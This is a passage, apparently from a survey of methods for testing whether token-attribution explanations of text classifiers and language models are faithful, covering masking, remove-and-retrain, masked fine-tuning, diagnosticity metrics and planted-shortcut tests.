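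*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, hiding it with the attention mask, and replacing it with the mask token. The average depends less on any one method, but readers can't tell from it whether the three agreed.

There is no agreed rule for large language models either, and many of them have no mask token. *DMDIntel* replaces tokens with whitespace. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the chosen tokens, up to 20% of the context, because deleting them would shift the positions of the others. *ICE* (2026) compares deletion with "retrieval infill", which fills the gaps with tokens drawn from the same distribution as the data, and concludes that the measured faithfulness depends on which one is used. Infill makes the text less strange, but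 the new tokens may carry some of the old ones' signal, which makes the score too low. For GPT-2 on Hindi text, however, the score was higher with infill than with deletion.

### How far masking moves a text from the training data

Crothers and colleagues used the internal outputs of BERT and RoBERTa to measure how unusual masked text is for these models. For each text, they averaged the second-to-last layer's output over all tokens to get an embedding of 768 numbers. They then tracked how the centre of each dataset's embeddings moved as they replaced more tokens with the unknown-word token, starting with the most important.

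Masking more tokens moved the centre further from its original place for both models and all four datasets. The 768 numbers also varied less across texts, apparently because the texts increasingly consisted of the same repeated token. On a set of tweets about climate change, masking half of an average tweet shifted the centre by 0.46 for BERT and 0.34 for RoBERTa, on a scale based on cosine similarity.

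The effect of masking on a text's embeddings depends heavily on the text's length. The sampled SST-2 texts average 12.25 tokens, and masking two of them moved the embeddings far outside the region occupied by ordinary texts. Masking two tokens had little effect in a set of Wikipedia comments averaging 97.22 tokens. However, Crothers and colleagues note that long texts need more masking before the predicted class changes. For the Wikipedia comments, they report averages of 69.6% of tokens for BERT and 88.2% for RoBERTa, by which point the text is far from anything in the training data. They infer that this distance from the training data may itself change the prediction.

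The averages count a comment whose class never changes as 100%, which applied to 9% of the comments for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa. If all these figures describe the same comments, the ones that did change class needed on average about 67% of their tokens masked for BERT, but only about 16% for RoBERTa. The inference is therefore reasonable for BERT and much weaker for RoBERTa. The measurements show that masked texts are unfamiliar to these models. This could plausibly lead to erratic outputs, but an unusual embedding doesn't prove that a prediction is unreliable.

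### Retraining after removal

One remedy is to train new models on the masked text, so that it is no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach for images under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every text in the dataset.
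2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of tokens in each text with the mask token, and keep the labels.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the top 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens and compare the two curves.

If the new models do worse than those trained after random removal, the attribution must have found information that matters for the task.

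If the retrained models don't do worse, ROAR is inconclusive, because the dataset may contain redundant information. For example, in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a faithful attribution may rank "great" first and give little credit to "liked", because the model didn't need it. With "great" masked, a new model can learn to use "liked" and be just as accurate, so the faithful attribution looks no better than a random one.

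Madsen and colleagues solved this with recursive ROAR. After each round of masking and retraining, they compute new attributions for the retrained model and use them to choose the next 10% of tokens. Once "great" is masked, "liked" should rank highest and be masked in the next round. They tested the method on synthetic data with 16 input features, only four of which were informative, and any one of those four could stand in for the others. With a linear model's weights as the attribution, recursive ROAR gave exactly the same curve as the ideal removal order, while ordinary ROAR did not. On clinical records about diabetes, simple gradients beat random removal only in the recursive version.

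To turn the curves into one number, they divide two areas:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the attribution's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked)

RACU stands for "relative area between curves". A score of 100% means the model's performance fell at once to its level on fully masked text, and a negative score means the attribution was worse than random. In tests on eight datasets with five seeds each, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa on SNLI and −13.9% for a recurrent network on the same dataset.

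Retraining has a side effect that Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. Suppose an attribution marks "bad" as strong evidence in negative reviews, so the researcher masks it there. The word now remains only in positive reviews, and a new model can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Performance may then rise as more words are masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

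The main limitation of ROAR is that its scores do not describe the model that made the original predictions. Each point on the curve comes from a new model, which may use evidence that the original ignored. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that recursive ROAR evaluates a model architecture, not a specific trained model. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can only judge large sets of explanations together, so users can't use it to check whether the explanation of one prediction is faithful. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since nine levels of masking and five seeds require 45 training runs for each explanation method on each dataset.

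### Training one model to handle masked text

Hase and colleagues proposed counterfactual training, a remedy that takes less compute. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The resulting model makes predictions on both complete and masked texts, so a researcher can compute the usual metrics on it without retraining. EVAL-X instead trains a separate model just for scoring, so the score again applies to a different model from the one that made the predictions.

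Counterfactual training made models far more robust to missing words. With the same tokens removed, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than with standard training, and the differences between replacement functions nearly vanished. The largest that Hase and colleagues still report is 2.23 points, between the attention mask and zero vectors with 80% of the tokens removed. On complete texts the new models lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average. The effect on comprehensiveness was much larger, as the scores for LIME explanations of BERT models show (all figures are percentages, so a comprehensiveness of 52.0 is 0.520 on the usual scale):

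| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, counterfactual | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| BoolQ | 74.2 | 73.8 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.8 | 57.4 | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| FEVER | 89.7 | 89.7 | 33.9 | 22.1 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| MultiRC | 69.0 | 67.8 | 39.8 | 28.6 |

On BoolQ, LIME's score fell by almost a third, although the model was about as accurate as before. Scores for explanations found by searching directly for a high score fell by as much as 24 points. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make the metric easier to satisfy, because it is easier to find tokens whose removal sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. However, the score for integrated gradients on SNLI rose from 34.0 to 43.2.

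Another possible explanation for the lower scores follows from Hase and colleagues' reply to the original objection. A model trained on different data is a different model. One trained on texts with most of the words missing may have learned to use more of the words, so that losing a few of them actually matters less. The experiment can't distinguish this from the masked texts being less strange to the model. Either way, a comprehensiveness of 0.52 on a standard model and one of 0.36 on a counterfactually trained model do not measure the same thing.

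Training also doesn't fully match testing. The masked training copies keep at most half of the text, while comprehensiveness in this study keeps between 50% and 95% of it. The training masks are also random, whereas the test masks depend on the explanation. Hase and colleagues tried training on real explanations to a limited extent, but this took a lot of computation, the explanations kept changing as the model learned, and the resulting scores were sometimes close to those of standard models.

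Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the idea to every amount of masking. A masked language model is one that learned language by filling in hidden words, as BERT and RoBERTa did. One might expect such a model to cope with mask tokens already. But its original training usually hides only 12% or 15% of the tokens, whereas a faithfulness test may hide all of them, and fine-tuning on complete texts can make the model forget the mask token. Their procedure, masked fine-tuning, has two parts:

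- Half of each training batch stays complete, to preserve normal performance.
- In the other half, each text gets its own masking rate, drawn evenly between 0% and 100%, and the procedure masks that share of its tokens at random.

RoBERTa models fine-tuned on 16 datasets, with five seeds each, showed no loss of performance on complete texts. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa model sometimes failed to train properly on two sets of artificial reasoning problems.

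They then tested whether masked text had become familiar to the models. When every token is masked, only the text's length is left, and a sensible model should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, which is clear evidence of erratic behaviour, while models with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level. Partly masked texts have no such reference point, so they used a statistical test called MaSF. It compares the model's internal values for a test input with those for randomly masked validation texts and returns a p-value, the probability of values at least this unusual if the input were familiar. They ran it on texts masked according to each explanation, to address the difference between random and deliberate masking. Masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. Passing doesn't prove that a text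 is in distribution, because the test can only provide evidence that it is not.

After that check, Madsen and colleagues measure faithfulness as in recursive ROAR, masking 10% of the tokens at a time and recomputing the attribution, but they use one model throughout. On SST-2, integrated gradients had a RACU of 45.3%, compared with 32.9% under recursive ROAR. They warn that the comparison is imperfect because the models differ and leakage affects ROAR.

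Masked fine-tuning gives a score for the model that developers can deploy, and they can calculate it for a single explanation. However, they have to choose this method before fine-tuning. Using it for an existing classifier would mean replacing the model, and the new model's scores would not apply to the old one.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that so much retraining is unnecessary. They keep the original model fixed and train only a small linear layer that corrects its outputs on masked inputs. On medical benchmarks with images, text and tables, this method was competitive with more computationally demanding remedies and sometimes better. If the result holds more widely, it would help people who can't retrain their model, although a score computed this way applies to the model together with its correction.

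### A definition that requires familiar interventions

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues (2026) build this requirement into the definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a model, a set of permitted interventions (such as replacing a token with the mask token) and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the attribution predicts the effect of each permitted intervention to within ξ.
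- *Validity*: the model's training included the altered inputs that the interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Agreement is a stricter test than AOPC because the attribution has to get the size of each token's effect right, not just rank the tokens correctly.

Most of the masking tests that researchers have run are not valid by this definition, so a comprehensiveness score on an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, high or low, doesn't show whether the explanation of the original prediction is faithful. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, meets the condition because its main training task is to reconstruct texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. The paper calls the mask token a "trained absence baseline", meaning that the model has learned how to respond when there is no information at a position. This applies the idea of masked fine-tuning in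 the first stage of training.

Validity is convincing as a requirement for a trustworthy test, but more debatable as part of the definition of faithfulness. An ordinary classifier reaches its predictions by some process, and an explanation of that process can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not anyone has a valid way to check it. The validity condition also doesn't settle what "absent" should mean. A model that has learned to fill gaps treats a mask token as a sign that some word was there, and it can often infer which one. Removing a predictable word will then have little effect, however much the model used that word when it was visible.

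### Whether masked text makes sense

Another common complaint about masking is that it turns text into nonsense. Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which texts reduced to their supposedly important words no longer made sense to human readers. This is a problem for plausibility, not faithfulness, because text that people can't read may still be good input for a model that has learned to handle it.

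A better version of the complaint is that removing a few words can change the right answer, so it seems wrong to train a model on masked text with the old label. Hase and colleagues answer that the model can see where words are missing, and should predict from the remaining words while allowing for what the missing ones might be. For example, masking "not" in the negative review "The film is not good" gives "The film is ___ good", still labeled negative. The model will also see this masked text with a positive label, when the hidden word was "very" or "really". Over many examples it can learn the proportion of each label for the visible words, which is the correct prediction.

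The same reasoning applies to the film-review fragment, where the classifier still gave "positive" a probability of 94.8% with only "words" visible. Positive and negative sentences are about equally common in SST-2, so a model trained on masked reviews should give a probability near 50%, unless "words" is much more common in favourable reviews.

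## Comparing explanation methods on one fixed model

Masking scores are most reliable when they compare explanation methods on a single model. Suppose methods A and B each name the k most important tokens in the same input, and a researcher removes each set with the same replacement function. The difference between their scores is

comprehensiveness of A − comprehensiveness of B = p(x without B's tokens) − p(x without A's tokens)

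When two explanation methods are compared on the same model and input, the model's original confidence cancels out of the difference between their AOPC scores. The lowest and highest AOPC that any token ordering can reach are also the same for both methods, because they depend only on the model, the input and the replacement function. Rescaling AOPC to these limits therefore can't change which method scores better on a given input, and Edin and colleagues found that it barely changes how methods rank over a whole dataset.

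*How Faithful Are Post hoc Explanations for Transformer Based Software Models* (2026) introduces an explanation method for models that read program code and compares it with six established methods on four models, using comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two statistical tests (Wilcoxon and Friedman). These tests suit the design because every method explains the same inputs, so researchers can compare scores input by input. A significant result means that the difference in scores is unlikely to come from the choice of inputs, but it doesn't show that a difference in faithfulness caused it.

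### What a higher score shows

If method A has higher comprehensiveness than method B, removing A's top-ranked tokens with this replacement function affects this model's output more, on average. That is evidence that A is more faithful, to the extent that the premises of masking hold. The score does not measure how well A orders the tokens further down the ranking. The better of two methods may still be poor, so a comparison also needs a random baseline.

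Using one replacement function for both methods doesn't fully remove the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, because the methods pick different words to replace. If one tends to pick neighbouring words and the other picks words scattered through the text, one set of altered texts may be further from the model's training data, and the scores may differ for that reason.

Which method ranks first can also depend on the metric. On the film-review sentence from Chan and colleagues, LIME ranked last by sufficiency and first by the fraction of tokens.

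Metrics can still disagree about which method is best when scores are averaged over many inputs. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* reports average scores for four methods on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, answering questions about capital cities. Attention is best by comprehensiveness and worst by sufficiency, and integrated gradients is the reverse. The best and worst scores differ by at most about 8%, so a researcher who reported only one of the metrics could present a slight advantage as a clear win.

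### Diagnosticity

When metrics disagree, researchers need some way to judge the metrics themselves. Chan and colleagues proposed diagnosticity, which is how often a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. Let u and v be explanations of the same prediction. Write u ≻ v if u is more faithful than v, and u ≻ᶠ v if metric F gives u the better score. The diagnosticity of F is

D(F) = P(u ≻ᶠ v | u ≻ v)

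Since the more faithful explanation is seldom known for certain, Chan and colleagues use pairs in which u is very probably more faithful:

Dε(F) = P(u ≻ᶠ v | P(u ≻ v) > 1 − ε)

They prove that this differs from D(F) by less than ε, so it is a good approximation if ε is small.

For each model and dataset, they built 8,000 pairs of explanations, each pair for a randomly drawn test input. One explanation came from a method chosen at random from six, and the other gave every token a random score between 0 and 1. The six methods were LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of integrated gradients and plain gradients. A gradient measures how steeply the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a token. One version of each gradient method averages the gradient's components, and the other takes the length of the gradient vector (its L2 norm).

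The datasets were SST, IMDB and a set of news articles called AG. The models were BERT and a small convolutional network. Averaged over the datasets, the metrics preferred the method's explanation to the random one this often:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Fraction of tokens | 67.6% | 64.0% |
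| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Most informative token | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute. But the averages obscure how close comprehensiveness and monotonicity are. Each has the highest diagnosticity in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. The main argument against monotonicity is that it takes a lot of compute on long texts.

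The result for the most informative token is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, mostly because of ties. Removing one token seldom changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually score 0, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which recent methods changed at most 14% of predictions this way.

A metric that can't distinguish two explanation methods on most single inputs can still separate them over a whole dataset. If masking one method's top token changes 14% of predictions and masking another's changes 5%, the methods get the same result on at least four out of five inputs, but the gap would be clear over a few thousand. Diagnosticity therefore matters most for checking individual explanations.

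### What beating a random ranking proves

A metric that scores serious methods above random rankings may still put two serious methods in the wrong order. In a review of 193 words, a random ranking will seldom have an influential word near the top, so even a crude metric should detect the difference. Two serious methods may share many of their top tokens, and any difference in their scores then comes from the few tokens where they differ. Chan and colleagues didn't test whether metrics order serious methods correctly. Causal diagnosticity, a later variant developed for the written explanations of language models, is meant to provide pairs that are harder to tell apart.

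The test also favours some metrics by construction. The correlation metric effectively compares an attribution with leave-one-out, which is one of the six methods. If the metric and leave-one-out remove words in the same way, leave-one-out gets a correlation of 1 and scores higher than the random explanation every time. Leave-one-out supplies about a sixth of the pairs, and without them the correlation metric's 66.9% on BERT would fall to about 60%. Comprehensiveness gets a smaller advantage, because leave-one-out always scores at least as high as a random ranking when the metric removes only one token.

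Sarpong and Commey describe a similar problem with another faithfulness test, which checks whether an attribution's scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Some methods, such as integrated gradients, pass automatically because they are designed to have this property. A comparison isn't neutral when the metric defines importance the same way as one of the methods being compared.

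### Planted shortcuts

Planted cues can replace the assumption that a method beats chance with a known answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed such a test for a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a few telltale words. They used SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. To each they added altered copies of existing texts, equal to 20% of the original data, in which invented tokens determined the label. There were three kinds of shortcut:

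- *Single token*: one invented token indicates one class and a second indicates the other.
- *Token in context*: the same two tokens indicate the class, but only if a third invented token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first indicates the class.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single invented tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone would not reveal the answer.

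They then checked that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts whose labels depended only on the invented tokens, every model trained on the mixed data reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while models trained on the original data got 50%. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the shortcuts. A faithful attribution should therefore rank the invented tokens highest.

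The main measure is precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that appear in the top one or two places of the ranking. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network:

| Explanation method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |
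| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of components | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |

The L2 norm of the gradient reached 0.99 or more on BERT in seven of the nine cases, although some researchers had dismissed it because it can't show whether a token counts for or against a class. On the LSTM, it usually found only one token of a two-token shortcut. Gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient by the token's own representation, found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but did poorly on BERT throughout. How methods rank on one model is therefore weak evidence of how they will rank on another, even for the same task.

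A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. On BERT with single-token shortcuts in IMDB, integrated gradients ranked the planted token first in 99% of texts with a mask-token baseline, 59% with a zero baseline and 28% with a padding-token baseline. If a paper reports that integrated gradients lost a comparison but doesn't give the baseline, the result is hard to interpret. LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the unknown-word token had appeared in BERT's input during fine-tuning.

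The test is limited because each result comes from one trained model and one run, and because a rule based on invented tokens is simpler than most of what a classifier learns. A method that finds such a rule may still miss evidence spread more widely across the text.

The results also cast doubt on the assumption behind diagnosticity. The mean gradient is one of the six methods that Chan and colleagues treat as very probably better than random. For single-token shortcuts in the toxicity data, it ranked the planted token first in 44% of texts, but the token's average rank across all texts was 43. In the remaining texts, its average rank must have been about 76, and a random ranking would on average place it higher in any text shorter than about 150 tokens. For some methods, ε may therefore not be small.

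### Soft masking

Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking of the tokens, not the sizes of their scores. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed soft versions that remove part of every token, in proportion to its score.

Soft masking sets some of the numbers that represent each token to zero at random. If aᵢ is the score of token i on a scale from 0 to 1, each of the token's numbers survives with probability

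- 1 − aᵢ for soft comprehensiveness
- aᵢ for soft sufficiency

A token with a score of 0.9 therefore loses about 90% of its numbers in the first test and keeps about 90% in the second. Zhao and Aletras then compare the resulting drop in probability, d, with the drop d₀ that follows when every token is replaced by zeros:

normalised comprehensiveness = d / d₀

normalised sufficiency = 1 − d / d₀

They count negative drops as zero. Higher is better for both scores, and the same normalisation applies to the ordinary "hard" versions.

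They tested the metrics with five explanation methods on four datasets. The average diagnosticity of comprehensiveness was 0.529 for the soft version and 0.394 for the hard one. For sufficiency, the figures were 0.462 and 0.349. But soft comprehensiveness was less diagnostic than the hard version on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset (0.406 against 0.434), and soft sufficiency was less diagnostic on AG (0.294 against 0.385). *Noiser* (2025), which introduces an attribution method for large language models, measures faithfulness by adding the two soft scores together.

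Soft masking has a serious weakness in that an attribution can get perfect scores without ranking the tokens at all. If an attribution gives every token a score of 1, soft comprehensiveness blanks the entire input, so d equals d₀ and the score is 1. Soft sufficiency keeps the entire input, so d is 0 and the score is again 1. Adding the two scores doesn't expose the problem, because the sum is also at its maximum.

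More generally, a method with larger attribution scores removes more of the text when measuring soft comprehensiveness and keeps more of it when measuring soft sufficiency. One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may show this effect. For a news article on which integrated gradients gave all tokens similar scores, hard comprehensiveness was 0.186 for integrated gradients and 0.194 for a random explanation. Soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 and 0.003, respectively. They present this as an advantage of the soft metric, but larger attribution scores could produce the same gap. A fair comparison would first rescale the attributions so that each method removes the same expected share of the input.

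### Why the two diagnosticity studies disagree

Zhao and Aletras's figure of 0.394 for hard comprehensiveness means that it preferred the method's explanation less often than a coin toss would. Chan and colleagues got about 75% from what is nominally the same metric. The two papers share a model and two datasets, so the choice of task can't explain the difference:

| Metric, on BERT | Dataset | Chan and colleagues | Zhao and Aletras, hard version |
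|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | SST | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Comprehensiveness | AG | 74.2% | 41.6% |
| Sufficiency | SST | 71.0% | 38.4% |
| Sufficiency | AG | 70.4% | 38.5% |

Zhao and Aletras don't discuss the gap. They used every combination of input and method instead of a sample, but a sample of 8,000 pairs has a margin of error of only about one percentage point.

The methods differ more. Zhao and Aletras left out LIME and leave-one-out, which work by removing words and so suit a removal metric. Their five methods were attention, attention scaled by its gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input. Gradient times input and zero-baseline integrated gradients did poorly on BERT in the shortcut test. But weak methods can explain a fall to about 50% and no lower,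 because a metric that compares two uninformative rankings should score each one higher half the time.

A metric falls below 50% only if it often ties or tends to score random explanations higher. Ties are plausible here because counting negative drops as zero makes some scores equal. The normalised score is also undefined when the model is at least as confident on the blank input as on the real one. If 45% of pairs had tied or undefined scores, and the random explanation scored lower in 75% of the rest, the metric's diagnosticity would be 0.41.

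Undefined scores can't fully explain the result on AG, though. Soft comprehensiveness has the same denominator and won 65% of the pairs there, so at most 35% can have been undefined. Even with 35% undefined, the hard version would score 0.49 if it won 75% of the rest.

Zhao and Aletras also found a legitimate reason why random explanations can score higher than those from an explanation method. In a long medical abstract, DeepLift's top 20% of tokens included many repeats of the drug name "aliskiren" and of words such as "from" and "in". The random selection was more varied, and removing it lowered the probability slightly more. Such repetition could matter in long documents but hardly in SST, where texts average 18 tokens.

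The weaker methods and the handling of ties probably account for much of the gap, but neither paper tests their effects separately. Diagnosticity figures are therefore comparable only within a paper, where the metrics are scored on the same pairs under the same rules.

### Explanations of different sizes and types

Masking more tokens usually raises comprehensiveness, whatever the quality of the explanation, so a fair comparison has to mask the same number for each method. Beyond a certain point, more masking also makes the test less discriminating. When Zhao and Aletras measured diagnosticity at each masking level, it rose and then fell on SST and AG, because large random selections start to include informative tokens. On MultiRC, masking 30% of tokens gave higher scores than masking 20%, but lower diagnosticity.

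Explanations are harder to match in size when they have different forms. In a fact-checking example from Sun, a list of important tokens might include the name "Rodney", but it can't show that the model matched the name in the claim with the same name in the evidence. Some methods therefore score pairs of tokens or pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring words). The top item covers one token in a token list and two in a token-pair explanation, but can cover many more in a span-pair explanation.

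Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, let the span explanation set the budget:

1. Take the top-ranked span pairs for an input and count the distinct tokens in them.
2. Go down the token ranking until it has supplied the same number of tokens, and down the token-pair ranking until its pairs cover that number.
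3. Replace the selected tokens with the mask token for comprehensiveness, or all the others for sufficiency, and record whether the predicted class changes.
4. Compare the results with random selections that match the average number of tokens.

For example, if the top three span pairs contain nine distinct tokens, each of the other explanations must also provide nine tokens. The scores count changed predictions, so they aren't comparable with ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

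The study covered two datasets, two models (BERT and BART) and three ways of computing importance, for 12 combinations. Single tokens had the highest comprehensiveness in seven combinations and token pairs in the other five. Spans had the best sufficiency in seven, and single tokens in three. Sun and colleagues explain that spans include context words that contribute little to the prediction, which lowers comprehensiveness, but also form coherent phrases, which helps sufficiency. Only single tokens consistently beat the random baseline on both scores. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, pairs and spans did not reliably beat it on sufficiency, so scoring better than other explanation types there may not mean much.

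Even with the same number of tokens, a few whole phrases surrounded by mask tokens are closer to normal text than scattered words are, which could give spans an advantage in sufficiency unrelated to faithfulness. The procedure also reduces a pair explanation to a set of tokens. It tests whether the prediction depends on both occurrences of "Rodney", but not whether the model connected them, which was the reason for using pairs.

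### Known answers in larger language models

A newer test, from *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, uses questions on which a language model's memory conflicts with the passage it is given. One passage, for example, places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, and one that answers "Newport" must have relied on memory. A faithful attribution should give the passage more importance in the first case than in the second. The test measures how much knowing the five highest attribution scores in the passage reduces uncertainty about which source the model used.

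The study compared four methods on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One of the methods, MechLight, is new. It finds the attention head (one of the model's many parallel attention components) that most favours the chosen answer over its rival, and uses that head's attention weights as scores. When passages contradicted the model's memory, leave-one-out typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty and MechLight about 17%. Integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9%.

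Comprehensiveness gives a different picture. These are the scores for two of the models on capital-city questions and on Fakepedia, a set of long passages with false facts. They measure drops in log-probability, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Model and dataset | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients | Attention | MechLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, capital cities | 122.7 | 118.0 | 127.9 | 119.3 |
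| Qwen2.5-7B, Fakepedia | 843.7 | 834.6 | 849.1 | 819.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, capital cities | 113.6 | 114.5 | 96.4 | 104.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B, Fakepedia | 815.6 | 811.1 | 614.1 | 691.1 |

MechLight, the best method overall in the known-answer tests, comes third or fourth in every row. But part of its success in those tests may come from information the other methods don't get. MechLight selects one head when the model answered from the passage and another when it answered from memory, and the test then measures whether the scores reveal which of the two happened.

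The contrast between leave-one-out and integrated gradients doesn't have this problem. Their comprehensiveness scores are within 4% of each other in every row, yet leave-one-out gives about twice as much information about which source the model used. The comparison includes no random baseline for comprehensiveness, so both scores might be close to chance. Comprehensiveness also measures something different: whether the top-ranked tokens mattered to a single prediction. The known-answer test measures whether the scores change when the model changes its source, so it is the test needed to find out whether a chatbot used the document it was given.

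## Comparing different models

Some researchers keep the explanation method fixed and change the model. If the method's explanations score better on model A than on model B, they conclude that A is more interpretable. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, suggested as much about BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned both models on three sets of reviews and used LIME to rank the words in 1,000 test reviews from each set. They then deleted the ten top-ranked words one after another and averaged the drop in the model's confidence in the correct label. The AOPC scores here are in percentage points:

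| Dataset | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, RoBERTa | AOPC, BERT | AOPC, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 95.3% | 7.78 | 0.35 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.4% | 87.5% | 33.43 | 0.01 |
| Yelp | 96.3% | 97.3% | 12.78 | −1.09 |

From these scores, Yoo and Qi suggested that RoBERTa "might be less interpretable than BERT".

RoBERTa's scores are so low that they may reflect a measurement error rather than poor interpretability. Rotten Tomatoes reviews are short, so deleting ten words removes much of the text, yet RoBERTa's average confidence hardly changed. RoBERTa classifiers in other studies don't behave like this. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, RoBERTa changed its prediction on SST-2 sentences after losing 25% of the tokens on average, and BERT after losing 22%. That study ranked the tokens with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley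 values by sampling. One of Yoo and Qi's BERT models also scored only 0.39 on Rotten Tomatoes. Its training data included reviews translated into German and back, and its accuracy was 85.7%, about the same as the ordinary BERT's. A measurement error seems at least as likely as a large drop in interpretability with no loss of accuracy.

Even with reliable measurements, the conclusion depends on three assumptions:

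- A perfect explanation would get the same score on both models.
- Both models respond to masked text in the same way.
- Training either model again with another random seed would give about the same score.

If all three held, the comparison would show that LIME describes BERT better than it describes RoBERTa. Another explanation method might describe RoBERTa better, since the methods in Bastings and colleagues' shortcut tests ranked differently on BERT and on an LSTM.

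### Score limits

Edin and colleagues use two linear models to show that perfect explanations can get different scores. The model f₁ is the one from the discussion of ground truth, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The other, f₂, has the same form with different weights:

f₂(x) = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all four inputs are 1, f₂ also outputs 1.0, and its weights are again the true attribution. Masking the inputs in the order of the true attribution gives these drops:

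| Model | One masked | Two masked | Three masked | Four masked | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| f₂ | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂. Neither explanation contains any error, but the explanation of f₂ scores better on both metrics because f₂ gets 70% of its output from one input, so its output falls sooner.

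If a linear model weighs n inputs equally, the drops are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and their average is (n + 1)/(2n). That is 0.625 for four inputs and close to 0.5 for a long text. If the model uses only one input, a perfect explanation scores 1.

Relying on few words may be a good property in a model, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately, with entropy. An attribution's entropy is highest when the credit is spread evenly, reaching 2 bits for four inputs. The attributions for f₁ and f₂ have entropies of 1.85 bits and 1.16 bits, respectively.

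Edin and colleagues suspect that decision-flip scores have the same problem, and the two linear models confirm this. If the output is a probability and the prediction changes when it falls below 0.5, f₂ changes its prediction after losing one input and f₁ after losing two. The fraction of tokens removed is therefore 0.25 for f₂ and 0.50 for f₁, although both explanations are again perfect.

The way a model combines its inputs matters too. In the earlier models f₃ and f₄, the pair x₁ and x₂ is worth 0.7 and the pair x₃ and x₄ is worth 0.3. Either input of a pair is enough in f₃, and both are necessary in f₄. The best order for f₃ is to mask x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, which gives drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 and an AOPC of 0.60. For f₄ it is better to break both pairs at once. Masking x₁, x₃, x₂ and x₄ gives drops of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 and an AOPC of 0.925. Edin and colleagues tried every order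 to find the score limits, the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking can reach:

| Model | How it uses its inputs | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
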